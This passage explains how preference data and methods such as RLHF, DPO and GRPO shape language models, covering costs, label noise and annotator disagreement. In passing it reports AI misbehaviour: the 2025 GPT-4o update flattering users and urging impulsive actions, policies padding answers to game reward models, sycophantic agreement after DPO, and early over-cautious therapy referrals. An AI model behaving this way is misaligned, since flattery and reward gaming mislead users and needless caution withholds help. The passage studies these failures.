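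Both policies learned from their own fresh answers, so on-policy training can't explain the difference, and neither can the number of labels. This makes the experiment better evidence for new labels than a comparison of RLHF with DPO would be. It does leave some other explanations open:

- Only a third of the mixture came from RLHF models. Another third came from picking the best of 16 answers, so a single extra batch of better answers might have worked as well as weekly updates.
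- Each policy trained on prompts taken from its own comparisons, so the prompts differed too.
- The group of crowdworkers changed over time. Bai and colleagues think that its quality probably improved, in which case later labels would have been better whichever model wrote the answers.

The result agrees with earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, in which simulated robots and Atari players did poorly when all the comparisons came at the start of training. But a program made those comparisons from the task's true reward, so the test doesn't show how much new human labels would add.

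New labels also help only with the question labellers are asked. Earlier in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the harmlessness data. Because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answer at each turn, the model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. More comparisons of the same kind would not have supplied those examples. Bai and colleagues recommended asking crowdworkers for the best answer instead.

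### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta ran the cycle on a larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, which it released in 2023. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared answers from two versions of the model and recorded how much better the preferred answer was. Meta collected their judgements in weekly batches, more than 1.4 million in all, and trained five successive RLHF versions. It collected judgements on the latest version's answers before each new round to keep the reward model accurate.

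Meta trained the early versions to imitate the best of several sampled answers, as scored by the reward model, and added PPO only at the end. From the third version on, Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT for both helpfulness and safety. With GPT-4 as a more independent judge, the final version won over 60% of comparisons. The margin was smaller among human evaluators, who chose the largest Llama 2-Chat model over ChatGPT for helpfulness in 36% of comparisons, called 31.5% ties and chose ChatGPT in the rest.

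Meta trained the third version only on answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds Meta also included the best answers from all earlier versions, which largely solved the problem. A developer who updates the training data should probably keep some of the old answers.

Llama 3, released in 2024, is a large-scale example of iterative DPO with human labellers. Meta used DPO instead of PPO but still collected new human preference pairs over six rounds. Each round relied mainly on the most recent pairs, which came from the best models of earlier rounds.

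Each new round of training gave Meta's models more labels and newer answers. Llama 2 also got more prompts and eventually a different algorithm. Its reward models were still improving as the labels accumulated, so part of the gain may have come from the larger number of labels. To separate the effect of new human labels from that of new answers, Meta would have had to train two copies of a model on the same new answers, with people labelling them for one copy and the old reward model labelling them for the other. Meta reported no such test for either model, and the experiment by Bai and colleagues did not make this comparison either.

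Lin and colleagues' runs of iterative DPO with a fixed reward model provide some indirect evidence. The second round added almost nothing, as one would expect if the policy had already learned most of what it could from the reward model, but they did not run a second round with new human labels for comparison.

### Do the new judgements have to come from people?

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the labellers with a language model in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. This model picks the better of two answers from the current policy, as summarised in *SAIL* (2026). On several tasks, human evaluators preferred the resulting models to ones trained on fixed pairs or with RLHF. So AI labels can lead to answers that people like, although the experiment doesn't show whether human labels would have done better.

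An AI labeller adds judgements from outside the original pairs, but it stays the same while the policy changes unless the developer updates it. If it overrates padded answers, it will keep overrating them.

Another person's judgement may add little on familiar kinds of answer. Bai and colleagues compared labels on about 320 pairs from the first two batches and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. It would therefore make sense to reserve human judgements for answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge.

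Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, try to find those answers with a committee of reward models. The policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each member of the committee votes for the one that it scores highest. The program then measures the disagreement as

vote entropy = −Σ p_j log p_j

where p_j is the share of votes for answer j. If a committee of ten votes unanimously, the entropy is 0. If it splits evenly between two answers, the entropy is 0.69, and if every member picks a different answer, it is 2.30. In each batch, the program finds the cut-off that best separates high values from low ones. It sends one pair of answers to the labeller for each prompt above the cut-off, and the committee labels a pair for each of the others.

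The policy learns from both the labeller's and the committee's labels with the DPO loss, but the committee learns only from the labeller's, since otherwise it would be training on its own guesses. The program also drops pairs for which individual committee members predict near-even odds, on the grounds that another label would add little information.

The table compares AERO with online DPO, which sends every pair to the labeller, and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses a committee but doesn't choose prompts by disagreement. The win rates come from AlpacaEval and include its correction for length.

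| Model | Starting win rate, % | Online DPO: labels, win rate | SEA: labels, win rate | AERO: labels, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 10.1 | 64,000, 12.9% | 45,300, 14.2% | 31,500, 15.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.1 | 64,000, 8.8% | 45,300, 11.5% | 27,300, 11.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.7 | 38,400, 40.5% | 27,300, 44.4% | 18,300, 44.4% |

AERO used 43–49% as many labels as online DPO and achieved higher win rates. Some of that advantage must come from choosing informative pairs out of 20 answers, which SEA also does. Compared with SEA, AERO mainly saved labels, and win rates on the two Llama models were about the same. On the smallest model, Singhal and colleagues also tested labelling the same share of prompts but choosing them at random. The policy did worse at every number of labels, so the gain came from choosing the right prompts to label.

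The labeller in all these runs was a reward model, whose labels are always consistent, so the savings with real people are unknown. A committee can also find only mistakes on which its members disagree. If all of them had learned from the old pairs that longer answers are better, they would all prefer the padded bathroom answer, and the method would never send it to a person. A developer using this method would presumably want to send people some of the unanimous cases too.

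### When people reward the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

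Changing the weight given to each signal can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 2.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 1.0 and 2.0. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 1.7 to 1.2. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.25.

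OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, but user ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the ratings. The company called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem, partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences were favourable. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users. A rating given right after an answer can't record whether the advice turned out well, and in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term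 feedback.

More human feedback may not always make a model better, because new labels bring the reward model closer to what people choose, including the choices they get wrong. Anthropic told its paid crowdworkers to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful, yet Bai and colleagues found that the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Another round of the same labels would have strengthened the reward model's bias towards such answers. Fixed pairs record the same errors, but training on them at least doesn't encourage the policy to keep finding new ways to please labellers.

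### Getting more out of each judgement

Users often say in their next message what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down alone doesn't show. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected such messages from about 149,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of the conversations and summarised what each of these users wanted. In the main version of the dataset, the rejected answer is the one the user complained about, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer from the summary. The full dataset has 20,281 examples. No user judged the preferred answers, so each pair is only partly human feedback.

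The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the GPT-4 version and then applied DPO. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 34.2%. But the same training on pairs that GPT-4 had written and labelled, with no users involved, raised it to 32.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the users. When the models being trained wrote the answers themselves, the WildFeedback pairs were ahead by 1.3 points for Llama 3 and 4.3 points for Qwen 2. With answers written by GPT-4, they were 1.2 points behind for Qwen 2. The prompts also differed between the two datasets, so these small gaps may not reflect the feedback.

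WildFeedback also has some of the same problems as user ratings. Conversations with a complaint outnumbered those with signs of satisfaction by about five to two, and most users left no usable feedback. Some users wanted harmful content. The researchers tried to exclude it with a safety instruction and a filter, but they warn that these are not foolproof. A user who complains about being corrected could also teach the model to stop correcting people.

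CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked paid annotators not only to compare two answers but also to mark the passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons from a list. The model that had written the answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a new preference pair, with the version after the change preferred to the version before it. Comparing and marking a pair of answers took annotators 455 seconds, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for a comparison alone, probably because they had to read both answers carefully anyway. The 277 marked answers yielded 1,303 preference pairs.

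Four people then compared the trained models on 40 new prompts. The model trained on stepwise rewrites reached an Elo rating of 1634, and the one trained on plain comparisons reached 1465. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the first model would beat the second about 73% of the time. With only 263 comparisons spread over seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of about 51% to 81%. The number of pairs doesn't explain the difference, since a model trained on just 277 pairs, each with an original answer and its final rewrite, reached 1612.

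The method doesn't combine easily with plain DPO. Training could break down completely on pairs that differed by one small change, so CH-Wang and colleagues used a related loss designed for very similar answers. They collected the feedback only once and did not test whether the model could have found the weak passages itself. The rewrites may therefore have helped mainly by producing better answers to learn from. If so, the comments might not have needed to come from people.

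## What does each method cost, and which do developers use?

Training on fixed pairs needs less computation, memory and engineering than RLHF, but human judgements can cost far more than either method's training runs. Once a developer has paid for human labels, generating fresh answers and scoring them with a reward model adds little cost, but having people label those answers too is expensive. Ai2, whose Tülu and Olmo models are among the best-documented open ones, uses DPO on pairs of answers that other models wrote, then reinforcement learning with mostly checkable rewards. Closed developers publish too little for a full comparison.

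### The price of a judgement

Developers often buy human comparisons from specialist vendors. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a fairly small contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks refining the instructions, and the buyer usually discards more data from the early batches than from the later ones. If a developer pays $10 a pair and discards a fifth of the pairs, each usable pair costs $12.50.

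Lambert doesn't say how many comparisons the $500,000 buys. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took 419 seconds per comparison. At that speed, a comparison costs $2.33 in wages for an annotator who earns $20 an hour and $11.64 for an expert who earns $100. (Both wages are invented, and the vendor's charges are extra.) Lambert notes that buyers also have to reserve expert labelling in mathematics and programming weeks in advance.

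AI labels are much cheaper. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) price an hour on an Nvidia H100 processor at $2 in *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). If a judge model ran on one H100 and compared one pair a second, it would label 50,000 pairs in 14 hours, for $28. The speed is a guess, but even if the judge were a hundred times slower, the labels would cost less than 1% of Lambert's contract.

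### Why PPO needs more memory

PPO may keep four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

The difference is larger than the number of networks suggests, because a network being trained takes up much more memory than a frozen one. In a common set-up, each parameter takes 2 bytes in a frozen network and about 16 in one being trained, because the program also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A network with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 14 gigabytes if it is frozen and 112 if it is being trained. The table adds up these amounts for networks of equal size.

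| Method | Learning | Frozen | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value function | Reference model, reward model | 252 |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 140 |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 |
| DPO with stored reference outputs | Policy | None | 112 |

An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so PPO needs at least four and DPO at least two, not counting the memory used to process text. Developers can reduce the memory PPO needs by using a smaller reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

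The last row is possible because the DPO loss uses only one number from the reference model for each answer, the answer's log-probability. A developer can compute these numbers before training and then remove the reference model from memory. For 260,000 pairs, they take up about 2 megabytes. PPO can't compute them in advance because the policy writes its answers during training.

GRPO saves memory by not using a value function. It also doesn't need a reward model if a program checks the answers. Ai2 switched to GRPO for the largest model in its previous family, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) notes that the reinforcement-learning stage no longer required a reward model.

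### Measured computing time

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the processor time for every stage of Olmo 3. The model comes in two sizes, each with an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. All four models were trained with DPO and then by reinforcement learning with GRPO. In the reinforcement learning stage, one group of processors generated the answers and another updated the policy.

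| Model | DPO, H100 hours | RL: writing answers, hours | RL: updating the policy, hours | RL total ÷ DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,305 | 472 | 17 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 68,500 | 27,400 | 145 |

At $2 per processor-hour, DPO cost about $1,300 for the 32B Think model, and reinforcement learning cost about $192,000. Most of the difference comes from generating text. The Think models' answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the processors that updated the policy were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new answers.

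These figures don't compare PPO with DPO on equal terms. The reinforcement learning had no value function, relied mostly on programs to check answers, and used different prompts from the DPO stage. A PPO run on short chat answers could use much less compute than the Think runs. The DPO hours also leave out the compute used to generate the pairs. Ai2 used about 4.9 million hours on another type of processor to generate synthetic data for the whole project, including the answers for DPO. Training on fixed pairs therefore still requires generating answers, but a developer has to generate them only once and can then reuse them.

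Most of the computing went into trial runs. Including them, DPO took about 67,000 hours across the four models, with fewer than 2,000 for the final runs. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million hours, including 115,000 for the final runs. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $135,000 for DPO and $2.8 million for reinforcement learning. DPO was still much cheaper, but it cost about 35 times as much as its final runs alone.

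### Engineering

Reinforcement learning needs one program to generate text quickly and another to train the policy, and the two have to stay synchronized. Even with the same model, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Ettinger and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting each token in the loss. They also ran the code the policy wrote on remote servers, so that slow tests wouldn't hold up training. The initial reinforcement-learning runs for the 32B Think model took about five days, including at least one lost to technical problems. Faults in the computing cluster also delayed DPO. Trying out several learning rates should have taken 18 hours but stretched over several days.

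Outside services can add to the cost. In a test reported in *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 50 steps of training a research agent with GRPO took 20–30 minutes each and cost about $350 in total search fees. The DPO runs had no search fees because the agent had already done its searches when it produced the training data. The DPO-trained agent scored lower than a reinforcement-learning agent of the same size on a Chinese web-search benchmark (26.6 against 31.8) but higher on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants (51.5 against 47.6). The two agents also had different training data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the method.

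### A worked budget

The following budget is an illustration. A developer wants to train a 32-billion-parameter model on its own answers and can either buy 50,000 labelled pairs at once or buy 10,000 in each of five rounds, retraining after every round. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- Lambert's $500,000 contract buys 50,000 usable pairs, at $10 each, and six weeks is enough to collect them.
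- Answers average 500 tokens. At the rate implied by the 32B Instruct run, writing 100,000 of them takes about 250 processor hours, or $500.
- Each DPO run takes 775 hours, or $1,550, as it did for Olmo 3. This is generous, since Ai2 assembled about 260,000 pairs for that stage.
- Training, testing and giving labellers the new model takes three days.

| Plan | Labels | Writing answers | DPO runs | Total | Time |
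|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 pairs at once | $500,000 | $500 | $1,550 | $502,050 | 45 days |
| Five rounds of 10,000 | $500,000 | $500 | $7,750 | $508,250 | 57 days |
| 50,000 at once, then five rounds of 10,000 labelled by a reward model | $500,000 | $1,000 | $9,300 | $510,300 | 60 days |
| 50,000 at once, then five rounds of 10,000 labelled by people | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $9,300 | $1,010,300 | 102 days |

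Splitting the same labels into five rounds raises the total cost by just over 1%. The bigger drawback is the 12 extra days, during which the labellers have no new answers to judge. The developer could avoid the wait by letting them continue with the previous model's answers, but then each batch would be one round out of date. Bose and colleagues also count the work of repeatedly updating and deploying the model among the costs of online training.

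The third plan costs about $8,000 more than the first for new answers, plus perhaps another $1,550 to train the reward model. In the fourth, people label the new answers, which adds half a million dollars and six weeks of collection. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do well to try a reward model first.

Iterative training is cheap only if the settings found in the first round still work in later ones. If the developer searches for new settings in every round, the cost of DPO would rise to about $54,000 for one round and $268,000 for five, assuming Ai2's ratio of total hours to final hours.

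### Stale data and public data

Fixed pairs become less useful when the model changes, because they contain no examples of its new mistakes. A developer who trains a new model each year may have to keep replacing labels, so fixed pairs can cost more over time than the first purchase suggests. Lambert adds that a team can waste data by buying it before the team's training system is ready.

Prompts stay useful longer than answers do. For the Think models, Ai2 reused tens of thousands of prompts from earlier public datasets, including UltraFeedback from 2023, but had newer models write all the answers.

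If the developer publishes the preference pairs, others can repeat the training with little computing power. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which texts a model has trained on, retrained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on Ai2's published DPO pairs using just eight processors. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the DPO stage of an OLMo 2 model with Ai2's scripts and almost the same settings.

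Outsiders can also trace faults to particular data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model went along with users' opinions more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed high after reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained on separate parts of the DPO data, the part that GPT-4.1 had judged led to less of this agreement than the part that simply paired a stronger model's answers with a weaker one's. Outsiders could audit fresh answers in the same way only if the developer saved and published the answers and their scores throughout training.

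### The open pipelines

Ai2 has used the same three stages since Tülu 3 (2024): SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The source of the pairs has changed most. For Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, a pool of different models wrote answers and a language model judged them. When Ai2 built Olmo 3 Think, few open models that wrote out their reasoning were available for such a pool, so Ettinger and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model write every preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one write every rejected answer. This produced up to 200,000 pairs without anyone judging them individually.

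Ettinger and colleagues chose DPO because further SFT on the larger Qwen model's answers made Olmo 3 worse. Training Olmo 3 with DPO to prefer those answers to much weaker ones still improved it. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that a large gap in quality helped little when neither answer came from the model about to be trained. But the tasks and models were very different, and an improvement over SFT doesn't show whether pairs with Olmo's own answers would have worked even better.

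For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 combined 125,000 pairs made by the same rule, 125,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models and judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations. It also adjusted answer lengths to encourage brevity.

The reinforcement-learning stage trains on fresh answers. Programs check mathematics, run code against tests and verify that an answer follows exact instructions. For open-ended chat, a Qwen 3 model scores each answer between 0 and 1, acting as a reward model. Ai2 put this stage after DPO because it brought larger gains there than directly after SFT. Ai2 also dropped the KL penalty to let the policy change more freely, and reported no over-optimisation or instability as a result.

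Ai2 extended its best reinforcement-learning run on the 32B Think model by 21 days, using 224 processors. At $2 per processor per hour, the extension would cost about $226,000.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL | Extended RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

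DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points. Reinforcement learning gradually erased that gain, while raising the scores for mathematics and exact instructions well above their DPO levels. The loss isn't inevitable, since the initial reinforcement learning didn't lower the 7-billion-parameter model's chat score. But a developer who cares mainly about conversation might get more from the inexpensive DPO stage than from a long and costly reinforcement-learning run.

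Other developers also mix methods. Of the eight research agents and related models that Zhou and colleagues list from other teams, six combined offline and online training, one used only offline training and one used only online training. Their own OffSeeker, released in 2026, uses only SFT and DPO, and its preference pairs were built from attempts scored by a language model. Zhao and colleagues find in their 2026 survey that recent systems increasingly combine offline examples, preference training and online reinforcement learning. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook also includes on-policy distillation among the core methods. In this method, a model generates answers and learns from a stronger model's guidance on them.

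### What developers keep to themselves

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their preference data comes from people and how much from AI. The companies normally keep their labelling instructions private too. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later deleted them, according to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Companies may publish a description of how a model should behave, but outsiders can't check whether the labellers followed it or how their choices affected the model. In its account of the 2025 GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI named several kinds of reward signal but didn't give their weights.

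Part of the reason is that vendor contracts often restrict the release of purchased data, an obstacle open developers face too. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public collections are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. Ai2 could publish the Olmo 3 pairs in full partly because models had written them and no vendor had a claim on them. As a result, outsiders can learn little about what human labels contribute from the pipelines they can study in most detail.

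## How does the quality of the preference data affect each method?

Most faults in preference data affect DPO and reward models in similar ways, because both learn from pairs through the same kind of loss. The four most important faults are wrong labels, labels that hide real disagreement, pairs whose answers differ in irrelevant ways such as length, and pairs of answers that the policy would rarely generate. The last fault hurts DPO more directly. The evidence doesn't support the common claim that reward models tolerate wrong labels better than DPO does.

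### Wrong labels

Suppose 90% of people would prefer answer A about the bathroom lock to answer B, and careless mistakes reverse one label in five at random. Answer A then wins

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a score gap of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and a 74% preference to a gap of about 1.05. A reward model trained on many such pairs learns a gap less than half as wide as it should be, and DPO learns the same narrow gap in its implicit reward. At β = 1, the best policy should make the ratio of A's probability to B's nine times what it is under the reference model. With the faulty labels, either method makes it only about 2.8 times as large.

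Random mistakes reverse the order of two answers only if they affect more than half the labels, but they shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones. With one label in five reversed, a unanimous preference produces a gap of only 1.39, while the gap for a 60% preference falls from 0.41 to 0.24. Lowering β can't fully repair this, because it stretches all the gaps by the same factor.

A wrong label also produces an unusually large update during training. Both losses scale each update by the probability the network gives to the outcome the labeller didn't record. If the network already gives A a 90% chance of beating B, a correct label for A has a weight of 0.1, while a wrong label for B has a weight of 0.9.

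If the developer knows the share of reversed labels, ε, there is a correction. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compute the loss L twice for each pair, once with the recorded order and once with the order reversed, and combine the results:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × L(recorded) − ε × L(reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

On average over the random mistakes, this loss equals the loss on correct labels. The same formula works for DPO and for reward models. But in the paper's analysis of a simplified policy, the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, where ε is the share of labels that are mistaken. That is 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% mistakes and 25 times as many at 40%. In practice nobody knows ε, so developers have to tune it.

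Correcting for label noise can also do harm when the labels are clean. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that plain DPO beat the robust versions on clean labels but fell behind its own robust version as the noise increased. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proposes a method that learns a separate weight for each pair instead of assuming one error rate for the whole dataset.

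### Do reward models tolerate wrong labels better?

Tests of reward models alone give the claim some support. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. The models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. Their predictions moved towards 50–50 as the noise increased, as the calculation above suggests, but they usually still ranked the better answer first.

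These percentages look better than they are because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that scored 70% with clean labels would score about 55% if it kept 79% of that accuracy.

DPO looks more fragile in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). Gao, Alon and Metzler trained 770-million-parameter models for summarisation and dialogue, using an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the source of correct labels. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The policies still beat the SFT model at 45% noise, but lost to it when the labels were completely random. Results were similar whether the mistakes were spread evenly or concentrated on close pairs, and a stronger KL penalty generally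 didn't help.

But a win rate measures the answers a policy writes, while accuracy measures only how well a model ranks existing ones. On accuracy, DPO does about as well as the reward models. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), reversing 40% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset lowered the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward from 63.6% to 55.2%. DPO therefore kept 87% of its original accuracy, even with more label noise than Shen and colleagues used.

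Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used both methods to train GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews in a positive tone, with the same faulty data for each. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, which could be at most 1. They started with 10,000 pairs that had a clear winner and reversed each label with a probability of 40%. In the table, the "smoothed" loss adds the term for the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which discourages the network from becoming too certain.

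| Labels and loss | DPO, average reward | PPO, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% reversed, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% reversed, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% reversed, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With the ordinary loss, DPO's performance fell less than PPO's. This contradicts the common claim, but it is weak evidence for DPO. After 400 of its 1,000 training steps, DPO's average reward was only 0.72, so stopping then would have left it behind PPO. The task was also easy, and the model was small.

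In theory, neither method handles noisy preference data better. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) assumes that the true reward, or the logarithm of the best policy's probabilities up to a constant for each prompt, is a weighted sum of known features. Under that assumption, RLHF and DPO both learn from noisy pairs by solving the same statistical problem, estimating the weights by logistic regression. A real reward model might still average out labelling mistakes better than a policy does, perhaps because it depends less on exact wording, but it would be unsafe to rely on this when deciding how carefully to check labels.

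### When people disagree

People who label preference pairs often choose differently. The agreement rates below come from three projects, with the first cited by Shen and colleagues.

| Data | What people had to judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Which summary is better | 76% |
| InstructGPT answers (Ouyang and colleagues) | How several answers rank | 73% |
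| Safe RLHF answers (Dai and colleagues) | Which answer is more helpful | 69.0% |
| Safe RLHF answers (Dai and colleagues) | Which answer is safer | 66.5% |
| Safe RLHF answers (Dai and colleagues) | Which answer is better overall | 61.7% |

When two labellers agree on 73% of pairs, their disagreements can come from mistakes or from real differences in preference. If each labeller independently picks the better answer 84% of the time, they will agree on 73% of pairs, and 16% of the labels, not 27%, will be wrong. The same agreement rate could also come from a dataset in which people are unanimous about 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. More careful labelling would help only in the first case.

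The reward model's loss in RLHF and the DPO loss both treat a minority view the same way as a labeling mistake. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the fitted score gap is 0.41, which is a fair summary of the group's opinion. But at β = 0.1, the best policy for that gap multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 58. With either method, a modest majority can therefore produce a model that almost never gives the other answer.

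In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested how well a popular open reward model predicts how people split between two answers. They took 25 pairs from each of six datasets and asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would divide on each pair. The model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the averaged estimates when the prompt had one correct answer, and at 0.57 when it had several. On two datasets that the model hadn't trained on, the correlation for prompts with several good answers was only 0.25.

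Their remedy needs no new human labels. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters judges each pair ten times, and the program computes a margin m from the number of votes for one of the answers:

m = | votes − 5 | / 5

loss = −log sigmoid( r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m )

A unanimous vote gives m = 1, so the reward model has to separate the scores more widely. A 5–5 vote gives m = 0 and leaves the loss unchanged. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers, and from 0.25 to 0.38 on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar group had only 34 pairs, so the size of its gain is uncertain. The three annotators were also guessing what other people would choose. Ten samples from one language model may be a poor substitute for ten people.

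For DPO, *PLC-DPO* (2026) separates wrongly labelled pairs from pairs that carry no information about preference. Reversing a wrong label makes sense, but an uninformative pair shouldn't push the policy in either direction.

### Differences that don't matter

If labellers tend to choose the more accurate of two answers, and accurate answers tend to be longer, then length also predicts their choices. A reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. DPO learns the same bias more directly. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the loss favours the whole preferred answer over the whole rejected one, except for any identical opening, whose terms cancel exactly. The loss doesn't indicate which words mattered.

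Lambert lists other habits that labels can reinforce, including a preference for certain formatting and for answers that begin well. Length and formatting are easier to detect and correct than flattery, which reflects what people like.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) looked for such effects in HH-RLHF. It compared two open reward models with 435 million parameters, one trained on three other datasets and one trained on those plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked which of 19 features each answer had. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the goals of the training, and the other 17 were possible distractions, such as eloquence and a positive tone. A regression then estimated how much each feature added to each model's score. Training on HH-RLHF raised the estimate for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the one for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so the reward model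 mostly learned what its developers intended, although it still rewarded eloquence.

The best-known figure from SEAL is an "alignment resistance" of 26%, the share of all 160,800 pairs in which the trained reward model gives a higher score to the answer that the human rejected. The abstract ties the figure to pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human, but the definition and the results cover the whole dataset. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier reward model ranked the answers correctly and the later one got them wrong.

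People disagree at about the same rate, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong or that training failed on them. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of the pairs, and manual checks confirmed that the answers were often hard to tell apart. Where both reward models contradicted the human label, GPT-4 Turbo's judgment matched the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both agreed with it. Some of the contradicted labels are probably mistakes, but the two reward models could also share a bias.

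Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell by three points. Making the preferred answer less positive in tone raised the odds of a wrong ranking by 13%, so tone had a modest effect on the score.

### Pairs that differ only where it matters

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tried to create pairs without irrelevant differences between the answers. In their method, CLAIR, the model to be trained writes an answer, and a stronger model improves it with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one.

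They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 32,000 prompts, and used GPT-4 Turbo for the revisions. Besides DPO, they used a loss of their own called APO-zero:

loss = −sigmoid( r(preferred) ) + sigmoid( r(rejected) )

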